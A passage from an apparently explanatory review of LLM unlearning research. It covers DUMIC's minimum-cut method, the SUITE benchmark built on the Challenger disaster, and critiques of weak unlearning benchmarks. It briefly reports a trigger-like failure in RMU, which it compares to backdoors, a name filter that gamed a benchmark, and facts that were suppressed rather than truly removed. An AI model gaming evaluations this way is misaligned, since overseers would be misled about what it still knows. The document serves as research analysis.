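Under the definition, deleting fact 3 is as good as deleting fact 4, but the choice matters to the family because one deletion makes the model forget a marriage and the other makes it forget who Wyatt's father is. Xavier asked for neither deletion. The second rule also isn't always true, since a husband may have children from an earlier marriage. An operator who follows it could delete true facts about Xavier to prevent a false conclusion about Camila.

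Wu and colleagues invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 other facts, such as birth years and jobs, and wrote 48 rules. They fine-tuned four language models on the facts and tried to make each model forget 55 family relationships, one at a time. For some targets, a minimal set contained more than ten facts. For more than half of the facts, a search found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets.

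None of the four unlearning methods achieved both a recall and an accuracy of at least 0.8. Gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B came closest, with an accuracy of 0.77 once recall reached 0.8. This means the model lost almost a quarter of its other facts when it had to forget only one. Accuracy fell more on other family relationships than on birth years and jobs. Gradient ascent did little damage when Wu and colleagues required the model to forget only the target fact itself.

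The scores are low partly because each algorithm received only the target fact, so it could remove the supporting facts only through damage that spread from the target. That damage also reached details about relatives that had no bearing on the target.

### Cutting the paths of inference

*Making LLMs Truly Forget*, also from September 2026, instead finds the supporting facts and adds some of them to the forget set. Its method, DUMIC, starts with a target such as "Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings" and works in three stages.

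In the search stage, the method asks the model for facts about Ron, then about the people in its answers, and continues until it reaches Ginny. It also looks for names that appear in the model's internal activity but not in its answers. In the selection stage, the method uses a language model to discard any chain of facts that doesn't support the target, and a multiple-choice quiz to remove facts that the model doesn't know with enough confidence.

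The last stage chooses which facts to delete by solving a minimum-cut problem. The program weights each fact by the model's confidence in it, then looks for the set with the lowest total weight whose removal breaks every chain.

| Chain | First fact | Second fact | Cheapest break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through Arthur | He is Ron's father: 0.9 | He is Ginny's father: 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Through Molly | She is Ron's mother: 0.8 | She is Ginny's mother: 0.6 | 0.6 |
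| Through Fred | He is Ron's brother: 0.5 | He is Ginny's brother: 0.9 | 0.5 |

Deleting all six facts would remove a total weight of 4.4, while the lowest-weight cut removes 1.8. After that cut, the model could still name Ron's parents but not Ginny's. The program removed Ginny's parents only because the model's confidence about them was lower, so the choice doesn't reflect which of the two would mind more.

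The researchers tested DUMIC on two 2026 models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, with 100 target facts from the Harry Potter novels. The first score in each pair measures how much unlearning weakened the chains that support the targets, and the second is the share of nearby facts on which the model's answer stayed the same. These results are for NPO with a retain term.

| Forget set | Qwen: chains weakened / nearby facts unchanged | Gemma: chains weakened / nearby facts unchanged |
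|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.555 / 0.948 | 0.387 / 0.926 |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.947 / 0.613 | 0.999 / 0.196 |
| Targets and the cheapest cut | 0.883 / 0.891 | 0.583 / 0.844 |

On Qwen, the minimum cut weakened the chains almost as much as deleting every supporting fact and did far less harm. It worked less well on Gemma, probably because the search missed more chains there. The search found 1,376 valid chains on Gemma, about half as many as a search of the researchers' own map of the novels (2,794). On Qwen, it found 2,618, compared with 3,197 using the map.

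Even Qwen's result may not be enough for someone who needs a fact to stay hidden. Its 100 targets averaged about 32 supporting chains each. If unlearning either broke a chain completely or left it untouched, a score of 0.883 would leave three or four chains per target, and a user needs only one to infer the fact. The score, averaged over five unlearning methods, also fell as the number of targets grew, from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.92 for 100 and 0.73 for 200. The researchers suggest that the search may have found a smaller share of the chains for the additional targets.

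For a private person, an operator would also have no source text like the novels the researchers used to build their map. A search could still follow the model's output about the person's relatives, employers and home towns, but nobody could check how many chains it had missed. Each chain it found would add facts about someone else to the forget set.

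## The Challenger disaster

Famous historical events are easier to work with than a private person's family ties because the main facts are on record and anyone can check an answer. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses such events to specify in detail what a model should forget and what it should keep. Its main example is the Challenger disaster of January 28, 1986, when the space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing the seven people aboard. The researchers chose it because it belongs to a longer history of space missions, which makes it difficult to remove on its own.

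### Few facts, countless questions

Peleg and colleagues describe unlearning as asymmetric. The facts to forget are few, but the model has to forget them however a user asks. The knowledge to keep is everything else in the model, which nobody can list, so an operator can supply only a sample of it, called the retain set. The choice of sample affects what the algorithm removes. If the retain set leaves out Challenger's earlier flights, for example, the algorithm may remove them along with the final flight. The researchers therefore argue that the retain set "defines the effective forget set".

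Their dataset, SUITE, covers both sides. Google's Gemini 3 Pro extracted 25 facts about the disaster, ChatGPT checked them, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. Each fact has a direct question, which names the disaster; a reverse question, which gives the fact and asks for the event; and an indirect question, which asks for the fact without naming the event. Each question has 15 further versions, ten paraphrases and five with a blank to fill in. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the versions for training and Gemini wrote those for the test, so that a model can't pass by learning one writer's style. The indirect questions appear only in the test.

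| Kind of question | Example | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | How many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger break apart? | Forget |
| Reverse | Which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff? | Forget |
| Indirect | After how many seconds into the flight did the disaster of January 1986 occur? | Forget |
| Close in meaning | In what year did Space Shuttle Challenger perform its first flight? | Keep |
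| Same word | What is the approximate depth of "Challenger" Deep in feet? | Keep |
| Same sentence form | How many seconds after the starting gun did Usain Bolt finish the 100m? | Keep |
| General knowledge | In what year was Julius Caesar assassinated? | Keep |

Challenger Deep, the lowest point of the ocean floor, has nothing to do with the shuttle, but a model that has only learned to avoid the word "Challenger" will get questions about it wrong. Similarly, a model that avoids questions about numbers of seconds will fail when asked about Usain Bolt's sprint times.

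The questions that are close in meaning come in 16 tiers. Tier 0 covers the shuttle itself, apart from the disaster. Tier 1 covers the loss of the shuttle Columbia, tier 2 the Apollo 1 fire, tier 10 the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge and tier 15 the International Space Station. Tiers 0 to 10 each have 25 questions for training and a different 25 for the test. Tiers 11 to 15 appear only in the test, to check whether a model keeps its knowledge of topics that the retain set never covered.

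The order of the tiers is debatable. The Chernobyl accident ranks closer to the Challenger disaster than Apollo 13, perhaps because Chernobyl and Challenger happened in the same year. For the Salem witch trials, another of SUITE's topics, other places called Salem rank closer than colonial America. A tier's number therefore reflects several kinds of closeness, including date, type of event and name. The tiers also differ in difficulty. Before any unlearning, Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, correctly answered 33.2% of the questions in tiers 1 to 10 and 64.8% of those in tiers 11 to 15.

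### Coarse and fine training data

Peleg and colleagues also built a coarse training set to find out how much the detail helps. They modelled it on an earlier benchmark by some of the same researchers. It contains only direct questions about the 25 facts, and its retain questions come only from tiers 1 to 5. They used each set to make Llama 3.2 3B forget the disaster, then gave all the resulting models SUITE's test.

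The test produces two main scores. The first is the share of the 25 facts that are recoverable, so each fact is worth four percentage points. A fact counts as recoverable if the model reveals it in answer to any version of any question about it. The second score, retained knowledge, is the average share of correct answers to questions about material the model is meant to keep. The original model scored only 51.1% on these questions because it lacked many of the answers.

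| Method | Facts recoverable, coarse / SUITE | Retained knowledge, coarse / SUITE |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 100% | 51.1% |
| GradDiff | 16% / 4% | 23.8% / 45.2% |
| NPO | 96% / 12% | 40.8% / 39.8% |
| PDU | 92% / 36% | 39.5% / 46.8% |
| RMU | 100% / 100% | 46.9% / 49.8% |
| JensUn | 12% / 0% | 45.7% / 49.1% |
| JensUn++ | 4% / 0% | 47.1% / 50.5% |

GradDiff is gradient ascent with a retain term. PDU treats unlearning as a constrained optimisation problem, and JensUn trains the model to answer "No idea". JensUn++ is the researchers' improved version of JensUn.

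Most scores improved with the finer data, some greatly. The exceptions were NPO's retained knowledge, which fell by a point, and RMU, which left every fact recoverable with either dataset.

A test as coarse as the training data would have missed most of these failures. Tests in the style of the earlier benchmark use only direct questions and measure retention with reworded questions from the training set. On such a test, NPO left 16% of the facts recoverable and seemed to raise retained knowledge from 27.7% to 76.5%, but only because the model had learned the answers in its retain set. On new questions from the same five tiers, the model's score fell from 36.0% to 20.8%.

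### What produced the improvement

Peleg and colleagues conclude that unlearning is "ill-defined" without a fine-grained boundary between what to forget and what to keep. The best evidence is tier 0, the questions about the shuttle's earlier history. The original model answered 44% of them correctly. With the coarse data, four of the six methods, including JensUn++, reduced this to zero. That data didn't specify whether the target was the disaster or the shuttle, and the four methods removed both. With SUITE's data, JensUn++ kept 36%.

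The gains in forgetting are weaker evidence because the two training sets differ in more than the boundary. The coarse set, unlike SUITE, has no reverse questions. With NPO, the model revealed 92% of the facts in answer to reverse questions after training on the coarse set, and none after training on SUITE. The share it revealed through direct and indirect questions fell much less, from 28% to 12%. So most of NPO's improvement probably came from training on the same facts in another form rather than from the change in boundary.

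GradDiff's rise in retained knowledge, from 23.8% to 45.2%, is also hard to interpret because smaller training steps may explain part of it. The researchers chose each method's settings separately for the two training sets, and GradDiff's learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, was ten times higher with the coarse set. Larger steps tend to do more damage. In the runs with SUITE's data, roughly tripling GradDiff's learning rate lowered retained knowledge from 45.8% to 39.7%.

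How the data are combined matters too. SUITE's training data pairs each question to keep with a question to forget in the same form, so the question about Usain Bolt accompanies the Challenger question it was based on. Breaking up these pairs raised the share of recoverable facts from 4% to 40% for GradDiff and from 36% to 72% for PDU. Leaving out one kind of retain question made less difference, at least for JensUn++. Without the same-form, same-word or general questions, JensUn++ still left no fact recoverable, and retained knowledge fell from 50.5% to between 48.5% and 50.0%. The researchers didn't try leaving out tier 0 alone, which would have been the most direct test of their claim.

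Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem*, credit the algorithm instead. They treat retaining knowledge as the main task and forgetting as a secondary one. When the gradients for the two tasks conflict, their method combines them so that the resulting step doesn't oppose the retain gradient. On the biology part of WMDP, this let the model keep 96.0% of its original MMLU performance, up from 44.6%, with about the same amount of forgetting. But an MMLU average can hide the loss of a neighbouring subject, as it did with RMU and virology, so this result doesn't establish that a better algorithm removes the need for a finer boundary.

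### One capital letter

RMU's failure is easy to miss if the model is tested only with direct questions. When RMU used SUITE's data, the model revealed only 8% of the facts in answer to direct questions, but 96% in answer to reverse ones. Peleg and colleagues found a likely cause in a model trained on the coarse set. They tried ten harmless questions containing the word "Challenger", including one about which letter appears twice in the word, and the model answered all ten with gibberish. When they wrote "challenger" in lower case, it gave plausible answers, though often wrong ones. RMU had apparently tied the forgetting to the capitalised word, which the reverse and indirect questions don't contain. This resembles the backdoor triggers that Shone and Dunlap described.

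Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) had earlier found something similar in biology, in *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*. They took ordinary MMLU questions and replaced one wrong answer with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the documents used for unlearning. The original Zephyr model generally did slightly better on the changed questions. After RMU, the same change reduced the model's accuracy by 28 percentage points, to nearly the level of guessing.

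Thaker and colleagues argued that such failures were a consequence of how researchers tested unlearning. They looked at 72 papers from 2024, and 82% of them used one set of questions to measure forgetting and a separate set to measure retention. If the two sets have little in common, an algorithm can do well by learning to tell them apart. The researchers gave several examples:

- They joined two TOFU questions, one about an author the model should forget and one about an author it should remember. A retrained model invented an answer to the first and got the second right. Two of the unlearning methods tended to treat both authors the same way, refusing both questions or answering both.
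- A filter that searched for the full names of TOFU's forgotten authors, and replaced any matching answer with a refusal, scored between 99.7% and 100% on forgetting and 100% on retention.
- One published method relied on a classifier to recognise WMDP questions. The testing software put a line naming the subject above each question, and the subjects to keep often included the word "college". Without that line, the classifier was right only 37% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

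Some of the same researchers later released BLUR, a benchmark with combined questions of this kind. According to the dataset description on AlphaNeural, existing methods do much worse on it, and simple approaches do better on average than more recent ones.

SUITE partly addresses this criticism. A filter for "Challenger" would miss the indirect questions and wrongly block the one about Challenger Deep, and no wording in the test comes from the training data. But SUITE never requires a model to refuse one half of a question and answer the other. It also has no retrained reference, because it targets knowledge the models acquired in their original training. Like Yoon and colleagues, Thaker and colleagues would reserve "unlearning" for specific training data. They would call the removal of a general topic "censorship" or "alignment", so by their definition SUITE mostly measures censorship.

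### Teaching a model to refuse

JensUn++ fits that description well, because it trains the model to refuse. For a question to forget, the target output is a sentence such as "Unfortunately, I am unable to verify this information." For a question to keep, the target is whatever the original model would have predicted, right or wrong. The method measures the distance from either target with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

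JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), where m is the average of p and q.

This distance has an upper limit, unlike the loss in gradient ascent, so the training can't push a prediction ever further away. The method minimizes

total loss = λ_f × α × forget loss + λ_r × retain loss,

where the two λs are fixed weights and α is the size of the retain gradient divided by the size of the forget gradient. Early in training, the model still matches the original on the questions to keep, so the retain gradient is small and the forget gradient would otherwise dominate. Multiplying by α keeps the two in balance.

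In half of the training examples, the refusal comes straight after the question. In the other half, it comes after part of the true answer, so the model also learns to stop partway through an answer. Without this second kind of example, 48% of the facts about the disaster were recoverable.

Peleg and colleagues then used SUITE to make three models forget four topics one after another: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness and Britney Spears's conservatorship. The table gives averages over the four topics.

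| Method | Llama 3.2 3B: recoverable / retained | Ministral 3 3B: recoverable / retained | Qwen3.5 9B: recoverable / retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 95% / 53.2% | 88% / 53.1% | 89% / 52.0% |
| GradDiff | 38% / 47.4% | 6% / 39.9% | 61% / 40.6% |
| NPO | 29% / 43.3% | 36% / 41.4% | 5% / 30.4% |
| PDU | 33% / 51.8% | 15% / 42.2% | 3% / 29.5% |
| JensUn | 14% / 50.0% | 4% / 47.9% | 2% / 52.5% |
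| JensUn++ | 3% / 51.6% | 3% / 50.1% | 3% / 51.0% |

JensUn++ did well on all three models, which gave almost no gibberish answers afterward. JensUn made Qwen forget slightly more than JensUn++ did, but 92% of Qwen's answers to questions about the forgotten facts were then gibberish. Removing all four topics at once with JensUn++ left 8%, 0% and 10% of the facts recoverable on the three models.

The older methods were much less consistent, although they used the same fine-grained data. On Llama, 80% of the facts about the Salem witch trials were still recoverable after NPO, 76% after GradDiff and 72% after PDU, mostly through reverse questions. The researchers had expected the trials to be an isolated topic with few side effects. They chose each method's settings by its test scores on the Challenger disaster, so the results for that topic probably overstate how well the methods work. They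 also compared coarse and fine data only for the Challenger disaster and only on Llama, so it is unclear how much the finer data help with other topics or models.

Even JensUn++ lowered tier 0 scores, from 44.0% to 38.7% on Llama and from 38.7% to 29.3% on Ministral. Removing the topics all at once reduced Ministral's score further, to 22.7%. These scores may also understate the over-forgetting. When asked what material covered the nose of the Challenger orbiter, the original Llama gave a wrong answer and the unlearned one refused. Both count as failures, so the new refusal doesn't lower the score.

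The forgetting held up well against questions in French and Spanish, riddles and role-play, which raised the share of recoverable facts by at most two percentage points when the topics were removed one after another. Further training on the answers to the retain questions, which contain none of the target facts, restored more. After JensUn++, it raised the recoverable share from 8% to 11% on Llama and from 0% to 23% on Ministral. The recovered facts can't have come from the new training data, so JensUn++ had suppressed at least some of them instead of removing them.

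### Who drew the boundary

Gemini proposed most of SUITE's boundary. Its instructions, which Peleg and colleagues published in full, were to choose facts with answers of one to four words, prefer details that a general history book would include, and exclude questions with only two possible answers because a model could guess them. These rules are sensible for an exam, but they also limit the target to short facts. A model could pass and still explain at length why engineers had worried about launching in cold weather, because that explanation doesn't fit in four words.

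The test also asks about the same 25 facts as the training data, in new words. It can detect whether a model has forgotten a fact only in certain wordings, but not whether it still knows a twenty-sixth fact about the disaster. SUITE therefore tests whether a model has forgotten a list of facts, though each list is named after a topic. The retain side is more demanding, with new questions in every tier and five tiers that never appear in training. The researchers acknowledge that their test may have blind spots, but say the riddles and translations revealed none. Those were versions of the direct questions about the same 25 facts, so they couldn't have revealed whether a model still knew other facts about the disaster.

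The boundary is less clear for topics about people. Jobs's illness is a target, but it would also be an obvious example of "Health crises of prominent business leaders", which is a tier to keep. For Spears, the forget set includes a widely publicised incident from 2007, before the conservatorship began, while the tiers to keep include celebrity mental health crises of the same decade. The instructions for the retain questions ban the target's name and its direct synonyms, which keeps the two lists nominally separate. They don't settle which list an event like the 2007 incident belongs to, and the person most affected had no part in that decision.

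A boundary of this kind requires little computing. Each topic has 425 or 450 pairs of training questions, and one run takes about an hour and a half, plus 45 minutes for the test. Human review takes the most effort, but the researchers don't estimate how much. They expect an operator with a real request to adjust the number of tiers and questions, and they suggest letting the model that has to forget propose the neighbouring topics.

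Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, point out that with questions labelled by hand, the work starts again for every new target. They automated it for the biology in WMDP. A language model assigned each exam question to a topic, which gave 584 topics. A search program then ranked up to 1,000 Wikipedia articles by their closeness to each topic, and the language model wrote five multiple-choice questions about each article, for a total of 352,961 after duplicates were dropped. The ripple effect at distance x is

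R(x) = average over topics at distance x of (accuracy before unlearning − accuracy after).

Eight unlearning methods tested on Llama 3 8B reduced performance most near the target and less with distance from it. Performance fell much less on questions closest to the exam's topics than on the exam's own questions, so the methods may have suppressed particular wordings more than the subject itself.

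This ranking gives a science something like SUITE's tiers, but it doesn't separate what to forget from what to keep. The article closest to the 2001 anthrax attacks is about turning anthrax into a weapon, and the third closest is about the bacterium, which doctors need to know about. An operator might want to remove only the article on weapons. Shared words can also distort the ranking. For Agent Orange, a herbicide used in war, the closest article is about a music album of that name, ahead of the one on related herbicides. Rinberg and colleagues deliberately let users decide what a good curve looks like.

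Sorting facts by hand into a list to forget and a list to keep would be harder for virology than for the Challenger disaster. The year of the shuttle's first flight and the time it broke apart are separate facts, so they can go on different lists. In virology, the same fact about how a virus enters a cell may help someone make a vaccine or a weapon, so it would have to go on both lists.

SUITE's forget questions all have short answers that a judge can check, but no answer key can settle whether a new picture of an olive grove is in Van Gogh's style. To test what the model should keep, someone could still rank painters by their closeness to Van Gogh, much as Amara and colleagues did with Cézanne and Bernard, and add sunflowers by other artists as the equivalent of Challenger Deep.
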